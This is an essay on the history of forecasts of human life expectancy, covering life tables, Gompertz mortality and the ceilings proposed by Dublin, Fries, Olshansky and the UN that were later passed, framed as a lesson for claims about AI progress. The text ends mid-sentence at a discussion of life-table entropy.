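# Life-expectancy ceilings and life-extension promises: a forecasting record and what it says about AI

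## What longevity forecasts measure and claim

Life expectancy is the average length of life in a population, calculated from the risk of dying at each age. It has almost doubled since 1840 in the countries where people live longest. Throughout the twentieth century, experts proposed ceilings that they said it would never exceed. Vaupel, Villavicencio and Bergeron-Boucher, in *Demographic perspectives on the rise of longevity* (2021), report that life expectancy passed these ceilings, often within a few years of their publication. Other people promised radical life extension, a rise in length of life far faster than the historical pace, and so far they have been wrong too. People now make both kinds of claim about artificial intelligence, some saying that it has reached a hard limit and others that a breakthrough is imminent. Many of the longevity forecasts are old enough to check, so they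 offer some evidence about how far to trust such claims.

Checking longevity forecasts takes care because writers have used the same words for different quantities. Wilmoth complained in *In Search of Limits* that "life span" can mean one person's age at death, the greatest age possible for the species, or the average for a population, and he blamed this confusion for some remarkable assertions.

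### The average and the greatest age

Demographers compute life expectancy with a life table. They take an imaginary group of newborns, usually 100,000, and apply the risk of dying at each age to the survivors until nobody is left. Life expectancy at birth is the total number of years the group lives divided by the number of newborns. Life expectancy at a later age is the number of years lived after that age divided by the number of people who reach it. In *United States Life Tables, 2024* (2026), by Arias, Xu and Tejada-Vera, 98,783 of 100,000 boys reach age 20 and live a total of 5,668,761 more years, an average of 57.4 each.

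A toy table with 1,000 births and four age bands shows how average lifespan can rise while the maximum stays the same. The risk of dying before age 25 is 40% in the "before" columns and 20% in the "after" columns, and the risks at later ages are the same in both. People who die within a band live through half of it on average, so the first entry for years lived is 600 × 25 + 400 × 12.5 = 20,000.

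| Ages | Risk of dying, before | Alive at start, before | Years lived, before | Risk of dying, after | Alive at start, after | Years lived, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–25 | 40% | 1,000 | 20,000 | 20% | 1,000 | 22,500 |
| 25–50 | 25% | 600 | 13,125 | 25% | 800 | 17,500 |
| 50–75 | 60% | 450 | 7,875 | 60% | 600 | 10,500 |
| 75–100 | 100% | 180 | 2,250 | 100% | 240 | 3,000 |
| Total | | | 43,250 | | | 53,500 |

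Life expectancy at birth rises from 43.25 to 53.5 years, but in both populations nobody lives past 100, and people who reach 25 live another 38.75 years on average. In the "before" population, 450 of the 1,000 people are still alive at 50, so a life expectancy of 43 does not mean that adults died at about 43.

Maximum lifespan, the greatest age any individual reaches, is therefore a separate subject with its own evidence. Jeanne Calment, who died in 1997 at 122, holds the record. Even if nobody ever lives longer than she did, the average lifespan could rise by decades before reaching her age.

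### Period, cohort and record life expectancy

Demographers can build a life table from either of two sets of death rates. Period life expectancy is the average length of life of an imaginary group that faces a single calendar year's death rates at every age. Cohort life expectancy is the average for people born in a given year, who face each new year's rates as they age. People born in 2000, for example, face the rates of 2026 at age 26 and those of 2027 at age 27.

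Period and cohort life expectancy differ widely. Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS), in *Past and projected period and cohort life tables* (2026), gives girls born in the UK in 2024 a period life expectancy of 83.3 years and a cohort life expectancy of 90.2. The difference of about seven years comes from the agency's assumption that death rates will keep falling as those girls grow old. *Period and cohort life expectancy explained* (ONS, 2023) puts the difference at around 8 to 10 years for people born in England and Wales between 1950 and 2000. The 1950 period figure would therefore have been too low by about that much as a forecast for babies born that year. A period figure summarises the mortality of one year and, as the National Research Council's *Mortality* (2000) puts it, "is not a prediction of future mortality", though newspapers often read it as one.

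Cohort life expectancy comes closer to what people want to know about their own lives, but nobody can confirm it until the whole cohort has died, because part of the figure is a projection before then. Forecasters who want their predictions checked within a few decades have to use period life expectancy.

Record life expectancy, which demographers also call best-practice life expectancy, is the highest period life expectancy of any country in a given year, usually for women. Swedish women held the record in 1840 with 46 years. Japanese women hold it now, with 87.33 years in 2025, ahead of South Korean women at 86.6 and Spanish women at 86.53, according to Japan Today's *Japanese women lead world in life expectancy for 41st straight year*. The record depends on which populations are included. Women in Hong Kong overtook Japanese women in 2013 in the main international database, but Vaupel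 and colleagues exclude them because Hong Kong is not a country.

### How the risk of death grows with age

The death rate at an age, which statisticians call the hazard, is the risk of dying at that age among those who have reached it. In 1825 Benjamin Gompertz, a London actuary who wanted better prices for annuities, showed that over much of adult life this risk grows by a roughly constant percentage with each year of age. In modern notation his rule is

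h(x) = a · exp(bx)

where x is age, a sets the overall level of mortality and b sets how steeply the risk climbs. The risk doubles every ln 2 / b years. With b at 0.1 that is 6.9 years.

Recent data fit this well. In the Social Security Administration's *Actuarial Life Table* for 2023, an American woman's chance of dying within a year is 0.30% at age 50 and 12.9% at age 90, or one doubling every 7.4 years. For men it is one every 8.1 years. The slope also varies little between populations. *Deciphering death* (Kirkwood, 2015) describes a comparison of India in 1900, Mexico in 1940, Sweden in 1949 and the United States at three dates, in all of which the risk of death doubled about every 8 years after age 40. Australians in Japanese prisoner-of-war camps in 1945 died at far higher rates than civilians at home, but their risk rose with age at the same relative pace, so hardship had raised a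 without changing b. Still, b is not exactly constant. *A unifying theory of aging and mortality* (Flietner, Heidergott and colleagues, 2025) reports that richer countries tend to have a lower a and a somewhat higher b.

The rule fails at both ends of life. Flietner and colleagues find that American men die more often than the rule implies before age 10, and also between 10 and 40, when suicide and risk-taking raise the death rate. A newborn American girl has a 0.51% risk of dying in her first year, a level women do not reach again until about age 56. Wilmoth notes that the risk keeps rising after age 75 or 80, but more slowly than exponentially.

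In this formula, lowering a postpones the risk of death to later ages. If medicine halves a and leaves b at 0.1, every adult has the risk that people about seven years younger used to have. Something close to this has happened. A Frenchwoman of 70 in 2017 had the same chance of dying within the year as a Frenchwoman of 60 in 1967, and a Japanese woman of 70 in 2017 had the same chance as a Japanese woman of 56 in 1967. At b = 0.1, a ten-year postponement means that the death rate at each age falls by about 63%.

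Gompertz's curve also sets no maximum age. Under the formula, the chance of surviving from birth to age x is exp(−(a/b)(exp(bx) − 1)), which shrinks very fast but never reaches zero. A maximum would require the risk of death to rise towards infinity at some particular age. Wilmoth calls it a fallacy to treat an exponentially rising risk as proof of a finite lifespan, as some writers have.

### Where the added years came from

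Preventing a death in infancy raises average lifespan far more than preventing one in old age, because the infant has many more years left to live. At 2024 American death rates, a newborn can expect to live 79.0 years and an 85-year-old another 6.7.

In the Social Security Administration's life table for women, 513 of every 100,000 girls die before their first birthday. If all of them survived infancy and then faced the ordinary risks, life expectancy at birth would rise by 0.42 years. About seven times as many, 3,550, die between their 85th and 86th birthdays. Preventing all of those deaths would add only 0.25 years, because the women saved would then face the high risks of 86 and beyond.

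The same arithmetic shows why the easy gains ran out. When only half a percent of infants die, preventing all of those deaths would add just 0.42 years to life expectancy. In 1840 large numbers of people died young, so any society that learned to keep them alive could add decades to its average lifespan without extending the lives of the old.

Before 1840 life expectancy generally stayed below 40 years, and famine, epidemics or war could push it much lower. Better food and living standards, smallpox vaccination and public health measures raised it during the nineteenth century. According to the National Research Council, the germ theory of disease and then antibiotics sped up the rise after about 1900. Between 1900 and 1960, death rates fell by close to 90% among Swedish women under 35, but only modestly among those over 60.

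Around the middle of the twentieth century, the main source of gains in life expectancy began to shift from younger to older ages. Vaupel and colleagues attribute most of today's rise to falling death rates after 65, and especially after 80. A Swedish woman of 85 had about a 17% chance of dying within the year in 1950 and a 7% chance in 2018. American women who had reached 65 could expect to live another 13.4 years in 1940 and another 20.7 in 2023, according to the Social Security Administration's *Period Life Expectancy* (2023).

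Record life expectancy kept rising by close to two and a half years per decade, while the source of the gains changed almost completely. A forecaster in 1950 who understood how life expectancy is calculated could reasonably have expected a slowdown, since further declines in deaths among the young could add little and nobody had yet seen death rates at 85 fall much.

### Three views of the future

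Vaupel and colleagues sort the researchers who are willing to speculate into three camps. One expects life expectancy to rise more slowly than before, perhaps towards a limit not much above today's record, and allows some chance that it will fall. Another expects the historical pace to last for several more decades or longer. The third, which they describe as a group of futurologists, expects a much faster rise from major biomedical breakthroughs. Most demographers, actuaries and gerontologists appear to stand somewhere between slower growth and the historical pace. (Vaupel was a party to the argument and favoured extrapolating the past.)

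Much of the disagreement concerns death rates at the highest ages. People who expect a slowdown can point out that mortality after 100 has barely changed. Unless that changes, life expectancy will not reach 100, however much mortality improves at younger ages. Those who expect the old pace to continue reply that the trend persisted through two world wars, the 1918 influenza and the Depression. They argue that it has so many separate causes that no single barrier or invention is likely to change it much.

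The breakthrough camp's forecasts depend on lowering b in Gompertz's terms. Vaupel and colleagues give the example of a treatment that would spread the deterioration people now undergo in one year over two. Past gains came mostly from lowering a, so the long trend offers little direct evidence for or against a change in b. Some in this camp go further and predict longevity escape velocity, the point at which medicine adds more than one year of remaining life expectancy per calendar year.

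### What a forecast needs before anyone can score it

To check a forecast later, people need it to specify a quantity, a population, a date and a probability. Vaupel and colleagues include many such forecasts. One, made with a standard method that extrapolates death rates at each age, gives a 95% probability that the period life expectancy at birth of Japanese women will be between 90.7 and 95.9 years in 2050.

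A forecast that omits any of the four is hard to judge. If the exact quantity isn't specified, 83.3 and 90.2 years are both correct life expectancies for British girls born in 2024. The population matters as much. Japanese women have passed a ceiling of 85 years, Japanese men, at 81.35, have not, and the midpoint between the sexes is 84.3, so whether the ceiling has been broken depends on whom the forecaster meant. Without a date, a pessimistic forecast such as "life expectancy will never exceed 85" can be proved false but never confirmed, while an optimistic one such as "a cure for ageing is coming" can be confirmed but never refuted.

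Official bodies often publish projections without probabilities. For girls born in 2024, the ONS gives a high variant of 94.0 years and a low variant of 87.1 around its main projection, to illustrate what other assumptions would produce. It does not say how likely the true figure is to fall between them, and it calls its figures projections, not forecasts. An outcome of 95 would therefore be awkward for the ONS but would not show that it had been overconfident.

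Overconfidence is a failure of calibration, the match between how confident forecasters say they are and how often they are right. Claims made with 90% confidence should come true nine times in ten, and a 95% interval should contain the true value 95% of the time. A single miss proves little, because a well-calibrated forecaster also misses one 95% interval in twenty. Judging calibration therefore takes many forecasts. Vaupel and colleagues suggest a way to get them without waiting, which is to forecast from one past date to a later past date, compare the forecast with what happened, and repeat for other periods and countries. They add that forecasters usually derive their intervals from how well a model fits old data, which is a poor guide to how well it predicts.

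Their figures for Japanese women in 2050 show how much the choice of method can matter. A method that assumes countries will converge towards an average gives a 95% interval of 88.2 to 93.2 years. Another, which extrapolates the distribution of ages at death, gives 94.8 to 99.4. The intervals do not overlap, so at least one will not contain the actual value.

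## How ceilings on life expectancy were derived and when they were passed

Oeppen and Vaupel argued against ceilings on life expectancy in *Broken limits to life expectancy* (2002). In a later version of the argument, a chapter in the Swedish Social Insurance Agency's *Perspectives on Mortality Forecasting* (2006), they cite more than a dozen publications from 1928 to 2001 that predicted a limit.

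Most of these forecasters started from the death rates of their own time and estimated how much further those rates could fall. Their ceilings differ because they used different methods and considered different populations.

### The lowest death rates that seemed attainable

In 1928 Louis Dublin, a statistician at the Metropolitan Life Insurance Company in New York, estimated the lowest death rate that each age group could reach and put these rates into a life table, which gave a life expectancy of 64.75 years. *Forecasts of the Population of the United States 1945-1975* (Whelpton, Eldridge and Siegel 1947) gives a life expectancy in 1919–20 of 54.0 years for white men and 56.4 for white women, so Dublin allowed for a gain of more than nine years over their average.

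Dublin's ceiling was out of date when he published it. Life expectancy in New Zealand was already over 65, according to the blog post *the rise of maximum life expectancy* (2016). Dublin could have objected that New Zealand's early figures leave out the Māori and describe a small, selected population of immigrants, but other populations soon passed his ceiling too. Dutch men averaged 65.7 years in 1931–40, and the midpoint between the figures for white American men and women was almost 66 by 1940–44. Dublin published a new limit in 1936 with his colleague Alfred Lotka, which Oeppen and Vaupel also count as a failure.

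Whelpton and colleagues, who prepared their forecasts for the US Census Bureau, took for each age the lowest death rate that any state had recorded in 1940. The rate for infant boys came from Oregon, and the rates for men in their early forties and early fifties came from South Dakota. White men who faced the lowest rate at every age would live 68.4 years on average, compared with the actual 62.0. Using the lowest rates from any foreign country gave 68.6. Some population had already achieved each of these rates, though none had achieved them all at once.

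The forecasters then judged how far death rates would fall by 2000. They made three sets of assumptions, here for native-born white men.

| Age | Fall in death rate by 2000, pessimistic | Middle | Optimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 | 45% | 55% | 60% |
| 20–24 | 40% | 60% | 75% |
| 50–54 | 10% | 35% | 60% |
| 60–64 | none | 15% | 50% |
| 70–74 | none | none | 20% |
| 80 and over | none | none | none |
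| Life expectancy at birth in 2000 | 66.2 | 68.6 | 72.1 |

Even in the optimistic column, the forecasters kept death rates after 80 at their early-1940s level, because death rates had fallen much less at older ages than in childhood. Between 1900–02 and 1940–44, the death rate of white American boys aged 1 to 4 fell from 17.5 per 1,000 to 2.4, while that of men aged 70 to 74 fell only from 71.0 to 65.3. At some ages above 50, national death rates in the early 1940s were still higher than Indiana's had been around 1901.

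They thought that death rates at older ages in the United States might never fall to levels other countries had already reached. Under their middle assumption, a man aged 60 in 2000 could expect to live another 15.4 years, compared with 17.3 years under the lowest foreign death rates from the years before the Second World War.

Whelpton and colleagues considered extending past trends by formula but decided against it, partly because the results might look "incompatible with present knowledge regarding causes of death". Instead, they chose curves that flattened out by 2000.

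Fewer people died in the first five years than even the forecasters' optimistic assumptions implied. Leaving aside the war, those assumptions implied 7,444,000 deaths in the United States between April 1940 and April 1945, and the actual number was about 7,311,000. The forecasters correctly noted that the error in their middle forecast changed the number of survivors by only about 0.1%, which was a fair reason not to worry about it in a population forecast.

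By 1999 the life expectancy of white American men was 74.6 years, according to the National Vital Statistics Report's *Estimated life expectancy at birth in years, by race and sex* (2002). That is six years above the middle forecast and two and a half above the optimistic one. (The official series includes white men born abroad, a small difference.)

It is debatable whether 72.1 was a ceiling. Oeppen and Vaupel treat it as one and connect it with a phrase about the "biological minimum of mortality", but Whelpton and colleagues used that phrase to explain why the gaps between native-born, foreign-born and nonwhite Americans should narrow. They described 72.1 as the result of the largest declines in mortality they considered reasonable by a particular year. It reads more like the top of a forecast range, and the outcome fell outside it.

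The French demographer Jean Bourgeois-Pichat derived his limit by sorting deaths by cause. In a 1952 essay on "biological mortality", which he updated in 1978, he separated deaths with outside causes, such as infections and accidents, from deaths caused by the ageing of the body itself. He reasoned that society could in principle prevent the first group, treated the second as given, and calculated the life expectancy that would result if only the second remained. His limit therefore depended on which causes he counted as biological. He included heart and circulatory disease, which doctors turned out to be able to do a good deal about. The National Research Council credits progress against these diseases with much of the gain in life expectancy among the elderly in rich countries since about 1960.

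### A natural lifespan of about 85

James Fries, a physician at Stanford, proposed in 1980 that each person has a natural lifespan that medicine cannot change. It might be 75 years for one person and 100 for another, and would average about 85. As medicine prevented early deaths, more people would die close to their natural age. On a graph of the share of people still alive at each age, the line would stay high and then drop steeply, so demographers call the process rectangularisation. Fries also expected people to fall ill later, which would shorten the period of illness at the end of life. This second idea, the compression of morbidity, became the better known.

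Fries extended two trends until they met and took the meeting point as the maximum life expectancy. *Compression of Morbidity 1980–2011* (Fries, Bruce and Chakravarty, 2011) repeats the calculation with newer data. American life expectancy at birth rose from 49.2 years in 1900 to 77.9 in 2007, or 0.268 years per calendar year. The average age at death of people who had reached 65 was higher, but it rose only about a quarter as fast. Life expectancy at birth cannot exceed that average, because it also counts people who die before 65. With these figures, the two lines meet in 2035, 28 years after 2007, at 77.9 + 28 × 0.268 = 85.4 years.

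The upper line, the average age at death of people who reach 65, is also rising. If nobody died before 65, life expectancy at birth would equal that average and keep increasing with it. The point where the lines meet shows when gains from preventing deaths before 65 would run out if both trends continued, but it doesn't limit gains from longer lives after 65.

The estimated maximum also depends on the period used. When Fries and colleagues measure the trends from 1980 instead of 1900, the lines meet in 2083 at 89.8 years, so they raised their American maximum from 85 to 90. They also write that the projections of 30 years earlier "remain current today", which is hard to reconcile with a five-year increase. The choice of 65 as the starting age affects the result too. They acknowledge that starting from 45 or 55 can produce a maximum below what some populations have already reached, and that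 starting from 90 or 100 raises the maximum to those ages, though the lines then take thousands of years to meet.

Their defence is that gains late in life have been small. Over the twentieth century, remaining life expectancy in the United States rose by about 6 years at age 65, 2.3 years at 85 and 1 year at 100. They add that morbidity can be compressed without a fixed lifespan, as long as illness is postponed faster than death. That seems right, so evidence for shorter periods of illness does not support the figure of 85.

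Rousson and Paccaud (2010), in *A set of indicators for decomposing the secular increase of life expectancy*, tested the part of Fries's thesis that concerns death. Using Swiss mortality data from 1876 to 2006, they calculated for each year the age by which 90% of people who had reached 50 had died. That age rose from 80 to 93 for men and from 81 to 96 for women. If Fries was right, it should have stayed nearly constant while deaths became concentrated below it.

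Deaths also became compressed into a narrower range of ages. Rousson and Paccaud divided the gain in average age at death between compression and longer lifespans, and compression accounted for 45% of the gain among men and 44% among women. For men, that is about 6 of the 14 years gained. The share depends somewhat on the starting age, and rises to about 55% if the group includes everyone over 10. If the natural lifespan were fixed, the share would be close to 100%. Compression and longer lifespans happened together in Switzerland, as Wilmoth had suggested they could.

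### The cuts needed to reach 85

In 1990, ten years after Fries, *In search of Methuselah*, by S. Jay Olshansky, Bruce Carnes and Christine Cassel, calculated how far American death rates would have to fall for life expectancy to reach each of a series of targets from 80 to 120 years. Earlier researchers had worked in the other direction, projecting death rates and then calculating life expectancy from them.

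They calculated that mortality would have to fall by 55% at every age for life expectancy at birth to reach 85. To judge whether that was plausible, they compared it with curing the main diseases of old age. Eliminating cancer, diabetes and all diseases of the heart and circulation would cut total mortality by 75%. They thought progress on anything like that scale was remote, and concluded that life expectancy at birth was highly unlikely to exceed 85.

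By Olshansky's own figures, life expectancy could reach the 1990 ceiling of 85 without a cure for every fatal disease. In *The Battle for Long Life Has Been Accomplished*, he estimates that curing cancer would add about three years to life expectancy and curing heart disease about four and a half, and that curing all fatal diseases would raise it to about 90. The 1990 ceiling was therefore a judgement about how much progress to expect, supported by a calculation of how much would be needed to reach 85.

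The 1990 calculation was correct about the size of the cut in death rates, 55%, but did not say how long such a cut would take at rates of decline that some populations were already achieving. *Biodemographic Trajectories of Longevity* (1998) reports that death rates among Japanese women in their eighties had been falling by about 3% a year since the early 1970s. At that pace, death rates would fall by 55% in 26 years without eliminating any disease.

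In 2001 Olshansky, Carnes and Aline Désesquelles checked the estimate against ten years of data from France, Japan and the United States, and reaffirmed it. Lee (2001) replied in a letter, *Predicting Human Longevity*, which starts from their observation that French life expectancy would reach 85 if mortality kept falling as it had between 1985 and 1995. A critic whom Haycock quoted in the trade publication BioWorld objected to the choice of years, saying that life expectancy had risen by a full year between 1995 and 1998, almost as much as in the whole preceding decade, and that including those years would have produced a much faster decline in mortality. The result, like Fries's meeting point, depended heavily on which years were included.

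### Hamilton's argument from evolution

Olshansky attributes the difficulty of going further to ageing itself, which becomes visible once enough people survive the diseases of youth. The evolutionary biologist W. D. Hamilton had given a theoretical reason in 1966 to expect ageing to be stubborn. He asked how strongly natural selection acts on a gene that changes survival at a particular age a. Up to a constant, the answer is

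s(a) = Σ e^(−rx) · l(x) · m(x), summed over all ages x above a

where l(x) is the chance of surviving to age x, m(x) is the average number of daughters born to a mother of that age, and r is the growth rate of the population. In a population of constant size, s(a) is the number of daughters that a newborn girl can expect to have after age a.

The number of children a woman can still expect to have falls with age and reaches zero at menopause. Selection removes mutations that kill children, because their carriers leave few descendants, but it doesn't remove mutations that kill only at 70, because their carriers have just as many children as anyone else. Over many generations, these late-acting mutations accumulate. On this view, the old body should fail in many ways at once, and repairing one fault would leave the others, so people could barely extend the human lifespan.

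The argument explains why bodies deteriorate, but it does not give a figure for maximum life expectancy. It also assumes that survival after the last birth does not help descendants, although grandparents help to raise grandchildren. And it does little to show how much a better environment can lower death rates among people whose genes stay the same. If late-acting mutations had built up into a barrier, death rates should climb very steeply just before it. But Oeppen and Vaupel cite experiments from 1992 on large populations of Mediterranean fruit flies and of *Drosophila* in which mortality rose more slowly at the highest ages. Olshansky also argues against such a barrier, writing that natural selection could not have produced "brick walls for longevity".

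### Limits written into official projections

The ceilings with the most practical influence were probably those in official population projections. Until the early 2000s, the United Nations assumed a maximum life expectancy that no country would ever surpass. *The Low-Fertility Trap Hypothesis*, a paper on European birth rates quoted in Econlib's *Unbelievably Good News*, gives the history. The 1973 projections set the maximum at 72.6 years for men and 77.5 for women. Many countries approached or passed these values, and by 1982 the UN had raised them to 75 and 82.5. Twenty years later, many countries had passed those too. In its next projections, the UN dropped the maximum but still assumed that gains would slow.

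A cap also affects forecasts for the countries below it, because their projected gains must slow as they approach it. Many national statistical offices modelled their projections on the UN's. The World Bank set its own limits, which life expectancy also passed. Oeppen and Vaupel cite a review of forecasts from 13 European Union countries in the early and mid-1990s. All 13 assumed that mortality would fall more slowly than before, and ten assumed that life expectancy would reach a final limit by a target date.

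Japan's official 1997 forecast put life expectancy in 2050 at 82.95 years for both sexes combined. By 2025, the midpoint between male and female life expectancy in Japan was already 84.3 years.

Errors of this size matter for pensions because a few more years of life expectancy means many more people in their eighties and nineties. According to the preface to the Swedish Social Insurance Agency volume, demographers had for decades underestimated how much survival after 60 would improve. Its editors wanted forecasts whose errors averaged out to zero, but these had all been too low.

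The range of opinion that officials consult can lower their forecasts of life expectancy. The Social Security Administration's *Literature Review of Long-Term Mortality Projections* includes Fries and Olshansky, who expect a biological maximum, but leaves out biomedical researchers who predict extremely large falls in mortality, on the grounds that their forecasts depend on future breakthroughs. The omission is defensible given how those forecasts have turned out, but leaving out the high end of a range lowers its middle. Oeppen and Vaupel recommended that any agency publishing a pessimistic scenario should also publish one with unprecedented gains.

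### Which ceilings fell, and on whose terms

The table compares each ceiling with life expectancy in the population it was meant for. Life expectancy had certainly passed the ceiling by the date given, and in some cases it did so earlier. For ceilings that cover both sexes, the comparison uses the midpoint between male and female life expectancy, except for the United States in 2024, where it uses the official combined figure.

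| Author and year | Ceiling in years | Population and sex | Passed by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dublin, 1928 | 64.75 | Both sexes, from American life tables | New Zealand by 1928; white Americans by 1940–44 |
| Whelpton and colleagues, 1947 | 72.1 in 2000 | Native-born white American men | White American men by 1997 (74.3) |
| United Nations, 1973 | 72.6 men, 77.5 women | Any country | United States by 1997 (73.6 and 79.4), leading countries well before |
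| Fries, 1980 | 85 | United States, both sexes | Not passed (79.0 in 2024) |
| United Nations, 1982 | 75 men, 82.5 women | Any country | Many countries by about 2002 |
| Olshansky and colleagues, 1990 | 85 | Both sexes | No country by 2025 (Japan 84.3); Hong Kong at about 85 |
| Japan's official forecast, 1997 | 82.95 in 2050 | Japan, both sexes | Japan by 2025 (84.3) |

The usual, harsher way of scoring these ceilings compares each one with the record life expectancy of the day, which women hold. On that basis, *the rise of maximum life expectancy* reports that the ceilings lasted five years on average after publication. Icelandic women had a life expectancy of 73.5 years in 1950, the highest in the world according to the Max Planck Institute for Demographic Research's *Age 100 Is within Sight* (2012), so Whelpton's 72.1 lasted at most three years by this test. But Whelpton's figure was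 for American men half a century later, so a record set by Icelandic women doesn't test it. American men also passed 72.1, but much later.

Fries and colleagues complain about comparing a national forecast with the world record, which they describe as "cherry-picking the best data for each year" and using women in place of both sexes. They have a point, and so do Ronald Lee and Juha Alho, who argue in the Swedish volume that no single country leads for long. The comparison therefore sets a forecast for one country against a record set by several.

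The complaint about comparing ceilings with the longest-lived countries is weaker when a ceiling rests on biology. If human bodies wear out at about 85 on average, that limit applies everywhere, and one country with a higher life expectancy is enough to refute it. The comparison is also fair for the UN's caps, which by definition applied to every country. It is still unfair to compare a limit for both sexes with a figure for women alone.

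Japanese women passed the 1990 ceiling of 85 years in the early 2000s and averaged 86.1 years in 2005–10, according to *Future Mortality in Low-Mortality Countries* (Caselli, Drefahl and colleagues, 2013). Many people took this to mean that the ceiling had been broken. But Olshansky now says that the estimate of about 85 was for both sexes combined, with 88 for women and 82 for men.

Haycock's article, published about ten years after the 1990 paper and before Japanese women had reached a life expectancy of 85, already describes the limit as one for males and females combined. This is evidence that Olshansky did not add that distinction afterwards to save the prediction. It is less clear how early he committed to the separate figures of 88 and 82, which appear in his 2024 article.

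On these terms, life expectancy in Japan is still below the ceiling. The 2025 figures for women, men and the midpoint are each about two-thirds of a year short of his 88, 82 and 85.

Hong Kong is closer still, with a recent life expectancy of about 88 for women and slightly over 82 for men, or 85 or slightly above for both sexes combined. Vaupel and colleagues leave the city out, but Olshansky can hardly do so, because he included it among the long-lived populations in his own 2024 study, which TIME's *Don't Expect to Live Significantly Longer, at Least Not in This Century* describes. But he speaks of a plateau at "around 85", and exceeding 85 by a few tenths of a year does not refute that.

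The 1990 estimate has lasted 35 years, far longer than the earlier ones, and Olshansky and his colleagues say they expected the slower growth of life expectancy since about 2000. But it is too early to call the estimate a success. Discover's *Staying Alive* reports Olshansky's view that even major advances in the care of the old would not push life expectancy much past 85 in the lifetime of anyone then living, so most of a century remains in which it could prove wrong. The estimate also made an exception for any widely available treatment that slows ageing, so a future rise to 95 might or might not refute it, depending on the cause.

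Fries's original ceiling of 85 years seems unlikely to be passed in the United States for a long time. American life expectancy is six years below it, largely because the United States has fallen so far behind other rich countries. Fries abandoned the number in 2011.

### Why so many of them were too low

The most consequential mistake was to treat mortality in old age as fixed. Japanese women who reached 65 in 1950 could expect to live about 13 more years. If that had never changed, preventing every death before 65 would have raised life expectancy at birth only to 65 + 13 = 78 years, very close to the UN's 1973 limit of 77.5 for women. Anyone who made this assumption was bound to arrive at a ceiling in the seventies, however optimistic they were about children and young adults. By the early 2000s, Japanese women aged 65 could expect to live another 22 years, which raises the result of the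 same calculation to 87.

The improvement among the old came late. *The Remarkable Improvements in Survival at Older Ages* (Vaupel, 1997) gives the average yearly fall in death rates for women in Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden, where the old records are reliable. For women in their eighties, the fall was 0.1% between the 1900s and the 1920s, 0.2% between the 1920s and the 1940s, 0.6% between the 1940s and the 1960s, and 1.7% between the 1960s and the 1980s. For women in their nineties, death rates did not measurably fall before the 1940s.

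Between 1930–49 and 1989–93, the yearly death rate of these Nordic women fell from 16.1% to 9.1% for those in their eighties and from 33.9% to 23.4% for those in their nineties. In England and Wales, a woman of 80 could expect to live about six more years around 1950 and about nine more by 1997.

Death rates after age 80 had been falling for about thirty years by 1980, when Fries proposed his natural lifespan. Forecasters were slow to recognize the decline partly because few people had measured it. Oeppen and Vaupel date the first thorough analyses to the 1990s. In the United States, demographers had long distrusted the figures for the very old because so many ages on death certificates and census forms were unreliable.

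Some still held, on principle, to the older view that death rates in old age could not fall much further. Vaupel quotes Leonard Hayflick, a pioneer of research on ageing, as saying that old age is the only cause of death among the old and that "nothing can be done about old age". If death rates had been near a minimum, they should have fallen most slowly in the countries where they were lowest. Vaupel found no such relationship. Japan had some of the lowest death rates in old age, and they were falling faster there than almost anywhere else.

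The forecasters also judged what medicine could ever do by the medicine of their own day. Whelpton and colleagues hoped for better treatment of cancer and heart disease but limited their forecasts to what the knowledge of the time seemed to support. They underestimated progress in infancy as well as in old age. Their optimistic assumption for the year 2000 was that 19.7 of every 1,000 native-born white boys would die in their first year. The risk for American girls is now about 5 per 1,000, and the difference between the sexes is far too small to explain the gap.

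In the early 1940s Ansley Coale, then a student at Princeton, used an alternative method. He projected death rates at each age by continuing their past rate of decline, without setting a lower limit in advance. One weakness of this method is that it assumes whatever drove the past decline will continue. But it lets forecasters allow for the effects of new treatments without having to imagine the treatments first.

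Oeppen and Vaupel also offer a social explanation, saying that the belief in a nearby limit survived through "ex cathedra pronouncements and mutual citations". The history of the 85-year limit fits that description fairly well. Fries derived it in 1980 from the point where two trend lines met. In 1990 Olshansky and colleagues used a new method, but they tested 85 because others had already called it the average biological limit to life. Something similar may have happened with 77.5, the UN's 1973 limit for women, which the demographer Tomas Frejka also gave as the most likely limit in work he published from that year on.

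## The straight line of record life expectancy and its slowdown

In the 2002 paper that listed the broken ceilings, Oeppen and Vaupel also proposed a way to forecast life expectancy without assuming a ceiling. For each year from 1840 to 2000, they plotted women's life expectancy in the country where it was highest. Sweden held the record in 1840, and Japan held it at the end of the period, with a life expectancy of almost 85 years. Several other countries held it in between, including Norway, Iceland, Australia and New Zealand.

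The points lie close to a straight line that rises by 0.243 years, or about three months, per calendar year. The line accounts for 99.2% of the variation in the record. The men's record also rose in a nearly straight line, but more slowly, at 0.222 years per calendar year, so the gap between the sexes widened from two years to six.

### From the line to a life expectancy of 100

If life expectancy were close to a limit, gains should shrink as the leading country approached it. Oeppen and Vaupel saw no such slowing in 160 years of records. They had another explanation for slowdowns in individual countries. A country that adopts what the leaders already know gains quickly until it catches up and more slowly afterwards, and a leader can fall behind. American women were ten years below the record in 1900, less than one year below it in 1950 and about five years below it in 2000. Someone who looked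 only at American figures after 1950 could have concluded that human life expectancy was nearing its limit, when the United States was falling behind other countries.

The argument works only against a limit close enough to have begun slowing gains in the leading countries. A life-expectancy limit of 110 years might not have slowed the record's rise by 2000.

Oeppen and Vaupel then extended the line. If the record kept rising by 0.243 years per calendar year, it would gain the remaining 15 years or so and reach 100 in about six decades, in the early 2060s. They called this "one reasonable scenario" and gave no probability, though they wrote that the central forecast should rest on the long-term trend. To forecast life expectancy in a single country, they suggested forecasting the record and subtracting the country's gap from it. If American women were between one and ten years behind the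 record in 2070, they would live 92.5 to 101.5 years on average, while the Social Security Administration had forecast 83.9.

In 2009 *Ageing populations: the challenges ahead*, a *Lancet* paper by Kaare Christensen, Gabriele Doblhammer, Roland Rau and Vaupel, forecast that most babies born since 2000 in countries with long life expectancy would live to 100 if life expectancy kept rising at its historical pace. *Will half of the 2000 birth cohort reach 100?*, by Spijker, Kashnitsky and colleagues, lists the age that half of the children born in 2000 would reach under this forecast: 104 in Japan, 102 in Canada, France and Italy, 101 in the United States and 100 in the United Kingdom.

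These ages are high because they are cohort figures, which assume that death rates will keep falling as the children grow old. The forecast therefore depends on large improvements in survival at very old ages, as Vaupel and colleagues acknowledged when they restated it in 2021. Nobody can score it fully before about 2100, but we can already check whether the pace it assumes has held.

### The dispute over entropy

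Olshansky, Carnes and Désesquelles had a mathematical reason to expect the line to bend. In a passage from 2001 that Oeppen and Vaupel quote in the Swedish Social Insurance Agency volume, they wrote that small but equal gains in life expectancy "require progressively larger reductions in mortality". They attributed this to entropy in the life table, a number that demographers calculate from the survival curve:

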